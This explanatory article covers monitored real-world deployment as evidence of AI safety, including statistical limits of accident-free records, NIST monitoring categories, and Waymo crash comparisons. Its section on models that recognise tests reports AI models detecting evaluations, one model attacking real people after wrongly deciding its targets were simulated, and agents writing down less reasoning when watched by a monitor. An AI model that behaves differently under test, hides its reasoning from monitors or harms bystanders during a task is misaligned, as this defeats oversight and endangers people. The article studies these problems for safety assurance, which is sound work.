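# Monitored real-world deployment as a means of assuring AI system safety

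## What monitored deployment is and why it is used as evidence of safety

Monitored deployment is the real use of an AI system while someone measures its behaviour and effects and has the power to intervene. Companies, hospitals and public bodies use it when they want to release a system before anyone has fully shown it to be safe, expecting to notice and correct harm as it appears. The practice is older than AI. In *Safe beyond sale*, Stein and Dunlop (2024) note that the US Food and Drug Administration follows the effects of medicines across the population, and that transport safety boards monitor and investigate accidents. Stein and Dunlop think AI may need such monitoring more than most products do, because nobody can reliably anticipate many of its harms before people use it.

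Suppose a clinic buys a triage assistant, a program that reads a patient's description of symptoms and recommends emergency care, an appointment or rest at home. The company that makes it first runs it on 2,000 old cases whose outcomes doctors already know. This is pre-deployment evaluation, which means testing before release, mostly under controlled conditions. The clinic then starts monitored deployment, using the assistant with real patients while a nurse reviews its recommendations, someone counts the disagreements, and the head doctor can switch it off. Exposure is the amount of use that could have led to harm, measured here in patients. It would be measured in miles for a self-driving car and in conversations for a chatbot.

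Assurance is justified confidence, open to checking by others, that a system meets a stated safety claim. A clinic director who feels confident after a month without known incidents does not yet have assurance. That would require a definite claim (say, that the assistant sends home fewer than one in 5,000 of the patients who need emergency care) and records that an outsider could inspect and find sufficient. A safety case is the structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The clinic's safety case would set out the claim, the test results and the monitoring records. It would also have to explain why results on past cases should hold for current patients. A safety case applies only to its stated setting, so one for adults at a daytime clinic with a nurse on duty does not cover a night-time telephone line for children.

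### Producing evidence and limiting harm

Monitoring can produce evidence about how safe a system is, and it can limit harm while the system runs. People often confuse these two jobs, but monitoring can do one without the other. Suppose a clinic's AI assistant advises a patient with chest pain to stay at home. A nurse who overrules the advice and records the case does both jobs. If she corrects the advice but records nothing, the patient is safer, but the clinic learns nothing about the assistant. If the clinic only stores conversations for researchers to read at the end of the year, it may collect excellent evidence without having protected any of that year's patients.

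They can also conflict. After a year without accidents, the clinic has a record of the assistant and the nurse working together. If it then drops the nurse's review to save money, the record no longer describes how patients are treated. Her corrections can be used to estimate the assistant's own errors, but they include only the errors she caught, and the assistant's advice may have swayed her judgement. The clinic could ask her to write down her own view before she sees the recommendation. This would help keep the assistant from influencing her, but it wouldn't reveal the cases that both of them get wrong.

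Three other measures often accompany monitored deployment, and their claims differ:

- A user warning, such as a notice that the assistant can miss serious illness, claims to limit harm by making patients rely on it less. It supplies no evidence of how often the assistant errs.
- Informed consent claims to make the exposure legitimate, because the patient knows of the risk and agrees to bear it. The assistant is exactly as accurate after the patient signs as before.
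- Data-subject rights belong to identifiable people whose personal data an organisation processes. They claim to give those people some control, for instance the power to see a wrong entry in a record and have the clinic correct it. That can limit harm to one person, and now and then a request will turn up a fault that affects many.

Of the four, only monitoring is presented as a way to measure safety, and a log of use is not enough to do that. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop argue in *Position* that reducing harm depends on evidence that causally links AI use to its effects. The clinic may know that the assistant sent forty people home on Monday, and a hospital across town may know that three people arrived in intensive care on Wednesday. Neither institution has evidence about the assistant's effects until someone joins the two sets of records and asks what a nurse would have advised the same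 three patients.

Measurement also does not limit harm unless somebody acts on it. The precedents Stein and Dunlop cite are mixed. Incident reporting in healthcare works best when combined with standard corrective actions, and accident monitoring and investigation sharply reduced transport deaths, but only in high-income countries.

### Why testing before release leaves a gap

Companies use deployment to learn what tests cannot show them. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) explain that most evaluations take place in controlled environments, which lack the variety of real interactions. In the clinic's old cases, for example, a clinician had written up the relevant facts in order, whereas patients write in fragments or in a second language and leave out pills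 they would rather not mention.

AI outputs are also typically non-deterministic, so the same input can produce different outputs. If the assistant gives dangerous advice once in 200 runs for a particular description of symptoms, a tester who runs that case once has a 199 in 200 chance of missing the fault. This is the easiest part of the gap to narrow, since testers can run each case many times. They can't close it entirely, because they can't repeat every possible case.

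The setting can change after testing. Stein and Dunlop note that a system may perform differently in a new context or when someone connects it to another tool, such as a web browser, and that people cannot foresee what two AI systems will do when they interact. For example, the clinic might link its assistant to the appointment system six months after the tests, or open a branch in a district with many more elderly patients.

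Testing still has advantages over real use. A tester can stage a rare emergency a thousand times in an afternoon with no patient at risk, while a clinic might wait years for one to occur. But testing alone cannot establish that the staged emergencies resemble the real ones closely enough.

### Models that recognise tests

The rest of the gap is specific to AI, because some models can recognise that they are being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), lists this among the main developments since the first edition. It reports that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

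The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests AI models before their release. In one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. AISI reported this in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), which describes the weakening of several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor. The Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技 reported the same figure in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, which the company offers to everyone with stronger safeguards against misuse.

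A little arithmetic brings out why this matters. Let *s* be the share of cases in which a model suspects a test, *a* its rate of harmful behaviour when it does, and *b* its rate when it does not. The rate that a tester measures is then

*s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*.

With *s* at 0.96, only about 40 in every thousand cases give any information about *b*. If *a* were 0.1% and *b* were 2% (both invented rates), the tester would measure a harm rate of about 0.18%. If the same model suspected a test in only a tenth of its real conversations, its harm rate in use would be about 1.8%, ten times the measured rate.

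The 96% figure does not show that anything of this kind happens with Mythos 5.2, because a model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it or acting on it. The figure also has to be compared with how often the model suspects a test in ordinary use. If it does so nearly as often with real customers, the tests are more representative than they appear from the figure alone.

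Anthropic's own measurements address behaviour more directly. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses figures from the model's system card, the document on capabilities and safety that accompanies a release. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity examined transcripts of automated audits, and a judge scored each from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice the model made. The share of transcripts scoring 6 or more was 43% for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change in behaviour. This objection seems fair, since a safety case would need both.

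It is also not obvious whether a model behaves better or worse when it suspects a test, because it can mistake real life for a test and behave worse as a result. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, an earlier model, Mythos 5, attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) re-created the situation in simulation and found that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the evaluation. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

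Real use avoids part of this problem, because real patients don't have to be made to look real, but a model may still behave differently when it is monitored. According to 凤凰网科技's account of the AISI research, OpenAI found that its AI agents wrote down markedly less of their reasoning once told that a monitor was watching. Where monitors in deployment read a model's reasoning, the monitoring itself can therefore reduce how much reasoning there is to read.

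### What NIST counts as monitoring

Rao and colleagues give the fullest official account of post-deployment monitoring. They define the post-deployment period as beginning once a system is at least partly in operation, so a trial at one branch of the clinic would count. They define monitoring as any type of measurement, possibly continuous, including tracking, evaluation and data collection. The term covers the AI system and the components that interact with it directly, but not studies of wider economic trends or of how many people adopt AI. The definition does not require that anyone be able to intervene, so it includes monitoring that only gathers evidence. "Monitored deployment", as defined earlier, is therefore the narrower term.

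Staff at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation did the work. They first drafted a set of categories from 23 papers, then held three workshops in April and May 2025 with about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies. They expanded the collection to 87 papers by following citations and participants' suggestions, and two reviewers sorted the workshop comments by theme. This produced six categories of monitoring, which the right-hand column below applies to the triage assistant.

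| Category | Question behind it | What the clinic might measure |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | The share of urgent cases that it marks as urgent |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Outages and slow replies |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to people, and of high quality? | Whether patients understand the advice, and whether nurses still question it |
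| Security | Is it secure against attack and misuse? | Attempts to extract other patients' details |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant rules? | Whether the clinic keeps the records that the law requires |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether local emergency departments fill with people who did not need to come |

The categories overlap, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge. An outage is an operational problem, but it can also harm a patient with a stroke who is waiting for a reply. They also found that workshop participants gave a larger share of their attention to human factors than the literature did, while the papers focused more on security. They suggest that human factors may be relatively underexplored. That would be worrying for a clinic, because its protection depends so much on a nurse continuing to disagree with the machine.

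This is a study of what experts say and write about monitoring. It does not test whether monitoring makes systems safer, and much of it lists obstacles, including the lack of trusted standards for methods and tools.

### Roles and dates in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, divides responsibility for such a system between its provider and its deployer. The provider, the software company in the example, develops the system or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer, the clinic in the example, uses the system under its own authority. The Act's strictest duties short of a ban apply to high-risk systems, which are those in its listed uses or in regulated products. Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the European Parliament and Council postponed them in the *Digital Omnibus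 on AI* (2026), citing the late preparation of technical standards and national supervision. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), by the law firm White & Case, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed uses, such as employment, education and essential services, and 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products, such as medical devices. A triage assistant might fall under either date, depending on how the law classifies it.

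### Exposure comes before the evidence

Whatever the law requires, monitored deployment produces evidence about a risk only after people have been exposed to it. The clinic's first patient relies on the assistant when the least is known about it, while later patients benefit from what happened to earlier ones. Bengio and colleagues describe a related "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which acting too early may entrench measures that do not work and waiting for conclusive data may leave society open to serious harm.

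How much this matters depends on the harm. If the assistant often books appointments of the wrong length, a week of use will reveal the problem and the clinic can fix it, with only some irritation in the meantime. Real use is a good way to find errors like this. If the assistant sends home one patient in 10,000 with a fatal condition, a clinic that sees fifty patients a day will wait 200 days, on average, for the first such case, and that patient will die. Waiting to observe a harm is not an acceptable way to learn its rate when a single occurrence would be a catastrophe.

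Keeping the assistant switched off also has drawbacks if patients wait hours for a nurse, and a clinic may reasonably decide that some exposure to risk is worth it. The clinic still has to say how much evidence it needs before using the assistant with the first patient, and how many patients without an incident would justify continuing.

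## How much safety a record without accidents can show

Under favourable assumptions, a short calculation gives the number of incident-free patients that the clinic would need. Let *q* be the harm rate, the probability that a single use causes harm. If *q* stays constant and one use has no bearing on the next, the chance of *n* harmless uses in a row is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. A high harm rate makes a long clean run improbable. To find the rate at which the run would have had only a 5% chance, set

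(1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *q*) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For small *q*, ln(1 − *q*) is very close to −*q*, so *q* ≈ 3/*n*. This result is called the rule of three. After *n* uses without harm, the harm rate is below about 3/*n* at 95% confidence.

The clinic wanted to claim that the assistant sends home fewer than one in 5,000 of the patients who need emergency care. Only those patients count as evidence, because the error can't happen to anyone else. To support the claim, the assistant would have to handle about 15,000 of them in a row without sending one home. If five of the clinic's fifty daily patients need emergency care, that will take more than eight years.

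Classical 95% confidence in a bound means that a system with a failure rate above the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of producing the clean record (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*). It does not mean that the system has a 95% probability of being safe. A system whose failure rate is within the limit may also fail to produce a clean record. If the assistant's true error rate were half the limit, it would have only a 22% chance of getting through 15,000 urgent patients without an error.

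A bound that sounds strict may also allow a lot of harm at scale. A million harmless conversations support the claim that fewer than three in a million cause harm. A chatbot that handled 100 million conversations a day could still cause harm in up to 300 of them daily and be consistent with that record.

### Roads and aircraft

The best-known use of this arithmetic concerns self-driving cars. US drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, and dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculate that a fleet would have to drive that far without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover the distance. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone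 cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

It takes less driving to assess the risk of more frequent harms. By the rule of three, only about 3.9 million injury-free miles are needed to show that a fleet's injury rate is no higher than the 2013 US rate of 77 per 100 million miles. This is why comparisons between human drivers and fleets such as Waymo's focus so heavily on injury crashes. But a good injury record doesn't show that the death rate is also low, because the faults that kill people may differ from those that cause ordinary collisions.

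Showing that a car is safer than a human driver is harder still. For a car whose true fatality rate is 20% below the human average, Kalra and Paddock's method requires about 5 billion miles of driving, with about 43 expected deaths. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that this method uses the Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few, and proposes an alternative for records with zero to ten fatal crashes. The objection is right about small counts but makes little difference here, because with 43 deaths an exact calculation changes the upper limit on the fatality rate by only about 2%.

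Aviation faced this problem earlier and in a more extreme form. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that their work began with requirements for a failure probability below 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) per hour in some safety-critical systems. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years of operation. A system that failed a thousand times as often as allowed would still have a 90% chance of running for 100,000 hours, more than eleven years, without failing, so no test of practical length can reliably distinguish it from a system that meets the requirement.

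Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, also considered alternatives to plain testing, such as extrapolating from the rate at which engineers find and fix bugs, modelling a system from its parts, and arguing from good engineering practice. They found limits to what each could establish, and found that combining them would let engineers demonstrate more safety, but not enough. They concluded that no solution then existed for systems relying on complex software.

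According to *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022), Western aviation authorities accept compliance with development guidelines for software and do not require a statistical demonstration. The UK's nuclear regulator asks for independent evidence that includes statistical testing, but usually for systems that each have milder requirements because other layers of protection back them up.

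### Conservative Bayesian inference

The rule of three does not use anything known before the first use, but Bayesian inference can. An assessor first assigns probabilities to the possible values of *q*, which together form a prior distribution, and then uses Bayes' theorem to shift probability towards the values that make the observed record more likely.

The choice of prior can determine the answer. Suppose an assessor treats every harm rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After 4,602 harmless uses, she can be 99% confident that the next 46 will be harmless, but only about 50% confident that the next 4,602 will be. A different prior would give different figures, and few assessors have evidence for one complete distribution over another. Strigini complains in *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs* that with standard mathematical priors "the engineers are asked to pretend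 they know more than they do".

Conservative Bayesian inference needs less from the assessor. In its simplest form, she states only *P*, her probability that the system has no dangerous fault and therefore a harm rate *q* of exactly zero. The remaining probability, 1 − *P*, may be distributed in any way over harm rates above zero, and the calculation uses the distribution that gives the least confidence in future safety.

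Suppose the system has completed *T* uses without a mishap, and the assessor wants to know about the next *k* × *T*. A faultless system was certain to produce the clean record. A system with harm rate *q* had a chance of (1 − *q*)ᵀ, which we can call *x*. If all the remaining probability falls on that one harm rate, the probability of the past record is

*P* + (1 − *P*)*x*.

For the past and the future both to be clean, the system must survive (*k* + 1) × *T* uses, which has probability

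*P* + (1 − *P*)*x*ᵏ⁺¹.

Dividing this by the probability of the past record gives the confidence that the future will be clean too:

(*P* + (1 − *P*)*x*ᵏ⁺¹) / (*P* + (1 − *P*)*x*).

The last step is to find the *x* between 0 and 1 that makes this fraction smallest. Considering one harm rate at a time is enough because the worst prior needs only one point in each range of harm rates to which the assessor has given a probability. Salako and Muhammad (2025) prove this for a more general version of the problem in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*.

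The table covers four possible hidden faults in a system with a clean record of 10,000 uses, for *P* = 0.9 and *k* = 5.

| Harm rate of the hidden fault | Chance of no mishap in the past 10,000 uses (*x*) | Chance of no mishap in the next 50,000 (*x*⁵) | Resulting confidence in no mishap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 95,000 | 90% | 59% | 96.3% |
| 1 in 27,000 | 69% | 16% | 94.0% |
| 1 in 14,400 | 50% | 3% | 94.9% |
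| 1 in 6,200 | 20% | 0.03% | 97.8% |

A possible fault lowers confidence only slightly if it is very rare, because it will probably stay hidden in future use too, or if it is common, because it would probably have shown itself already. Confidence is lowest for a fault between these extremes, one that causes a mishap about once in 27,000 uses. If the possible fault is of that kind, the clean record lowers the probability that the system is faulty from 10% to about 7%. A faulty system would then have an 84% chance of a mishap in the next 50,000 uses, so the overall risk of a mishap in that period is about 6% and the confidence that there will be none is about 0.94.

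These figures depend on the ratio of future to past use, not on the length of the record. With the same *P*, a clean record of 100 uses would also give 94% confidence in the next 500. Most of that confidence comes from the assessor's initial 90% belief that the system has no fault. That belief alone guaranteed at least 90% confidence about any amount of future use, and the record added four percentage points.

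So *P* needs strong support. Bishop and colleagues think a high *P* is plausible for simple safety monitors, such as a device that brakes when a fixed obstacle approaches too quickly, in a controlled setting like a mine or a factory. As reasons for caution, they cite the early Space Shuttle software, which had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system, which was certain to destroy the rocket.

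A fixed safety rule is much less suited to a triage assistant that reads free text than to an obstacle detector. The clinic could add a rule that sends every patient with chest pain to hospital, and engineers could check that rule thoroughly. But a person or program would still have to recognise that "an elephant sitting on me" describes chest pain.

Bishop and colleagues do not expect ordinary self-driving cars to be fault-free either. For such systems, the assessor can instead state a probability that the harm rate is below some very small value. Over short periods, this works almost as well as a probability that the system is fault-free, but confidence in future use can never exceed what would be justified if the harm rate were exactly that value. Developers need better evidence from other sources to exceed that limit.

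Zhao and colleagues used a prior of this kind to revisit the figure of 275 million miles. If an assessor starts out 90% confident that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, she needs 69 million fatality-free miles to be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as they are. If she starts out only 10% confident, she needs 476 million. A cautious treatment of prior evidence can therefore require more driving than a method that ignores it.

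### The confidence horizon

Engineers can also ask how much further use a clean record justifies. The confidence horizon is the amount of further use for which past use without a mishap supports a chosen level of confidence that no mishap will occur. If the assessor's *P* and her chosen confidence give *k* = 5, then 10,000 clean uses give a horizon of 50,000 more uses. The table shows some of the values of *P* that Bishop and colleagues calculated were required for different horizons. The second column applies to a fleet that grows at a constant rate.

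| Horizon as a multiple of past use (*k*) | Horizon in calendar time, growing fleet | *P* for 90% confidence | *P* for 95% confidence | *P* for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.05 × past time | 89% | 95% | 99% |
| 10 | 2.32 × | 86% | 93% | 99% |
| 5 | 1.45 × | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 1 | 0.41 × | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 0.2 | 0.095 × | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| 0.04 | 0.020 × | 0.92% | 7.1% | 53% |

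In the top row, the assessor must be almost as confident before the first use as she hopes to be afterwards. Bishop and colleagues attribute to Littlewood and Strigini the point that confidence about a future much longer than the record must come mostly from before the record began. The lower rows are more encouraging, since an assessor who initially gives the system only an even chance of being faultless can still be 95% confident that it will run without an accident for a further fifth of its past use.

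Even if each of these small steps carries a risk of no more than 5%, the risks add up. With *P* at 0.5, the chance of an eventual mishap, as assessed before the first use, may be as high as 50%, however short the steps.

The calendar column is there because a growing fleet uses up its horizon faster. Suppose a factory adds cars at a constant rate and every car drives the same distance each month. The number of cars then rises in proportion to time, and the total distance driven rises with the square of time. After a time *t*, the horizon allows total use to reach (*k* + 1) times its present amount. If the fleet takes a further time *h* to get there,

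(*t* + *h*)² = (*k* + 1)*t*², so *h* = (√(*k* + 1) − 1) × *t*.

For *k* = 5, the horizon is *h* ≈ 1.45*t*. A year's clean record therefore covers about the next seventeen months, but it would cover five years if the fleet stayed the same size. The production rate cancels out, so the horizon is the same for a large factory as for a small one, as long as neither increases its production rate. If a manufacturer doubles production after five years, the horizon drops from 7.2 years to 5.8.

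The time a trial's record covers falls most sharply when the trial becomes a product. Bishop and colleagues describe a two-year trial of five industrial vehicles, after which ten new vehicles start work every month. With *k* = 5, the trial's record would have covered the original five vehicles for another ten years, but it covers the growing fleet for only about ten months. Use of software can grow much faster. If a company tests a chatbot in 10,000 conversations over a month and then opens it to the public, the chatbot might reach its horizon of 50,000 conversations within hours.

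### Correlated uses and unnoticed harm

All these figures hold only if uses are independent, the system and its setting stay the same, and somebody notices every mishap. Real deployments rarely meet all of these conditions. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post on an engineering mailing list by a co-author of the 2020 study, defends the calculations because they show that a claim is overoptimistic if it fails even under ideal conditions. The post adds that people still claim great safety on seriously inadequate evidence.

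Test results are not independent when easy cases come in clusters. For example, the assistant might go through a summer in which nearly everyone has a sprain or a cold. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, model this by adding one number, the probability that a failure follows a failure. The tests are independent if that probability equals the ordinary failure rate, but if it is higher, both failures and successes cluster. In the extreme case, every test repeats the first result, so a system with a failure rate of one in 10,000 has a 99.99% chance of passing every test, whether there are ten tests or ten million.

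Salako and Zhao find that if the assessor merely allows some chance of positive correlation, and the system cannot be completely fault-free, her conservative confidence rises with the number of clean tests, reaches a peak and then falls towards zero. Any failure rate above zero becomes a poorer explanation of a clean run as the run gets longer. Perfect correlation explains a clean run of any length equally well, as does a broken judging procedure that marks every answer as correct, so both gain probability at the expense of the other explanations.

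Even a small doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly weaken the safety claim they support. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives an example in which a system passes 100,000 tests. If the assessor is sure that the tests are independent, she can be 99% confident that the failure rate is below 4.7 in 100,000. If she assigns a probability of just 0.35% to positive correlation between the tests, the lowest upper bound she can support at the same confidence is one in ten.

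Testing is not worthwhile for some assessors until they have other evidence, either that the software is sound or that their tests vary. Suppose an assessor is 70% confident that a reactor's protection software is faultless and gives a 30% probability to positive correlation between test results. All her doubt about the software could then fall on cases where the tests reveal nothing, so her conservative confidence stays at about 70% however many tests the software passes. Language models raise the same problem, because if a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, a thousand passes may give the tester little more evidence than the first one did.

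A few failures can help an assessor become confident in a system, because a mixed record rules out perfect correlation between outcomes, which would have produced all successes or all failures. Her confidence can then approach certainty as successes accumulate, provided her prior confidence in the system was strong enough. But if she had thought positive correlation at least as likely as the system meeting its design goal, her conservative confidence after a few isolated failures is zero, and no number of further successes will raise it.

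An assessor also needs many more uses to regain confidence after a failure. Salako and Muhammad consider one who wants 99% confidence that the next 46 uses will be free of failure. If her prior treats all failure rates as equally likely, she needs 4,602 uses in total with no failures, 9,229 with one and 46,239 with nine. If she specifies that prior only in part and assumes the worst case, she needs 46,861, 52,320 and 245,460. If she has stated only *P*, a single failure permanently destroys her confidence, because it proves that the system has a fault and she has set no limit on how bad that fault could be. When developers fix a fault, it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume that the fix changed nothing than to restart the count from zero, according to research on stopping rules that Salako and Muhammad cite.

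Missed harms weaken the rule of three. If the clinic notices only a share *s* of the assistant's errors, *n* uses without a noticed error support an upper bound of 3/(*s* × *n*) on the harm rate. If nobody knows *s*, the record supports no bound. If patients wrongly sent home go to a different hospital, and the clinic hears about only one in five of them, it needs 75,000 urgent patients without a noticed error, instead of 15,000, to support the same bound.

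### New settings and new versions

Like a safety case, a record without accidents applies only to the conditions it covers. Bishop and colleagues warn against using summer driving to predict winter accidents and point out that a single test car cannot sample all the regions where a future fleet will drive.

Software updates raise the same problem more often. Carrying the whole record over to the updated system is justified only if the assessor is certain that the update did not make the system less safe. On the strictest view, an updated system is a new system and its count returns to zero, which would waste a great deal of evidence if the update only corrected a spelling mistake.

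Zhao and colleagues calculated the cases between these positions. Suppose a car has driven the 69 million fatality-free miles that gave 95% confidence of parity with human drivers, and its maker then releases a new version. If the assessor is certain that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, it needs no further miles. If she is 99% sure, it needs about 19 million miles of its own. If she is 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, far more than the old version needed in total. The new version can need more miles because the assessor began with a 90% belief that the old version was a hundred times safer than human drivers, whereas she believes only that the new version is probably no worse than the old one. The same figures apply when an unchanged car moves to a city that is probably no more dangerous.

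More accident-free miles by the old version can even reduce confidence in the new one. In the worst case compatible with the assessor's beliefs, her doubt about the update rests on the possibility that the old version was very safe and the new one is mediocre. Each additional accident-free mile by the old version makes that possibility more likely.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini show in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (2022) that a stronger belief removes this effect. The assessor must believe that, however safe the old version really was, the new one has some probability, φ, of being at least as safe. They call this "unconditional improvement". It is a reasonable belief when engineers add an independent safety monitor and change nothing else, because the new system should then fail only in situations where the old one would also have failed.

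Under this condition, a longer accident-free record for the old version always helps, but confidence in the new version on the day of the update cannot exceed φ. If a regulator wants 95% confidence and experience suggests that such improvements backfire 3% of the time, a long enough record could in theory allow release without new testing. If they backfire 10% of the time, the remaining confidence has to come from the new version's own record in use. The proof covers only the limiting case of a very long old record, and it does not apply to changes made to improve performance.

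For the triage assistant, the condition might hold if the company adds a filter that can only send more patients to hospital. The old version would then also have sent home every patient whom the new version wrongly sends home. If the company instead replaces the underlying language model, the new model may be better on average and still fail on patients whom the old one handled correctly, and the company has no simple argument that it won't. Until someone has one, the safest course is to restart the count.

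## Comparing harm in use with a baseline

Most systems in wide use have already had accidents, so the useful question is whether they cause less harm than whatever they replace. Suppose the clinic's assistant has sent home 4 of 10,000 patients who needed emergency care. The director can't tell whether that is good until she knows how often her nurses make the same mistake with similar patients. If they make it 10 times in 10,000, the assistant reduces the harm by

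1 − (4 / 10,000) ÷ (10 / 10,000) = 60%.

This comparison needs only two counts of harm and two amounts of exposure, but someone has to decide what counts as harm, whether the two groups of patients are alike, and how much of the difference could be luck. Here luck could explain all of the difference, because four observed errors are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of about 1 to 10 in 10,000.

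Driverless taxis are the most fully developed example. Companies must report their crashes to the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and Waymo also publishes how many miles its cars drive.

### The study at 56.7 million miles

In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) examined all the miles Waymo's cars drove without a human driver through January 2025. They took the crashes from federal reports and the miles from Waymo's website. For the human benchmark, they used police-reported crashes and state mileage data for the same types of vehicle and road in the same places.

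The comparison covered crashes with any reported injury, those in which an airbag deployed, and those with a suspected serious injury or a death. Minor collisions would have made a poor comparison because Waymo reports contacts that few human drivers would report to the police. In 41% of the collisions Waymo has reported, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than one mile an hour.

Waymo had significantly lower rates of all three outcomes. Injury crashes were 79% less frequent, according to the company's summary in Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). Kusano and colleagues also sorted the crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where injury crashes were 96% less frequent (confidence interval 87% to 99%). No type was significantly more common than among human drivers, but for the rarer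 types this is weak evidence that Waymo did no worse.

The choice of roads can change such results a great deal. Suppose a city's human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown, for an average of 2.8. If a taxi fleet does four-fifths of its driving downtown, the fair benchmark is 5.2, the rate human drivers would have if they drove where the taxis do. Kusano and colleagues reweighted their benchmark in this way. In Waymo's newest figures, the human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Using the Phoenix benchmark for the San Francisco cars would give a reduction of 66% instead of 90%.

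Waymo cannot match the human benchmark to its taxis by time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so if the taxis do more of their driving at night than other cars do, the benchmark underestimates how often human drivers would crash driving the same hours.

A mistake over units can also distort the comparison. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed once in 100. A company that counts every crash involving one of its own cars has to use the second rate as its benchmark. Nationally, human drivers had 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles in 2022, so using the crash rate instead of the crashed-vehicle rate would make a taxi fleet look about 1.8 times as dangerous relative to human drivers as it really is.

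### The record to June 2026

Waymo's figures now cover 271.3 million miles in five metropolitan areas. They imply 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,024, and 80 crashes with an airbag deployment instead of 437. Both are reductions of 82%. For crashes causing serious injury or death, they imply 3 instead of 58, a reduction of 95%. Given random variation in so small a count, the reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

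| Injury crashes by type | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Secondary, following an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | 59% |
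| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Rear-end collisions make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes but only a sixth of the injury crashes expected from human drivers. In most of them, another vehicle probably drove into the taxi. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that in the more severe rear-end crashes across all US driverless fleets, the driverless car was struck about eight times as often as it struck another vehicle. The struck car may still have contributed to the collision, for example by braking abruptly.

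Waymo's totals pool every version of its software, which is a problem if an updated system needs a fresh count. The problem is getting easier to deal with as mileage grows. The previous update, which Waymo (2026) published in June, covered about 220 million miles to the end of March and gave reductions of 94% for serious injuries and 82% for the other two outcomes. Subtracting its figures from the newer ones leaves about 50 million miles driven in three months, with roughly 28 injury crashes against 160 expected for human drivers. One quarter's driving is therefore enough to check the injury rate of recent software, but far too little to check the death rate, since human drivers would cause only about half a death over that distance.

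### Deaths

Human drivers would not have caused many deaths over the whole record either. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts the US rate for 2025 at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles. Over Waymo's distance that gives

271.3 million × 1.10 / 100 million ≈ 3.0 deaths.

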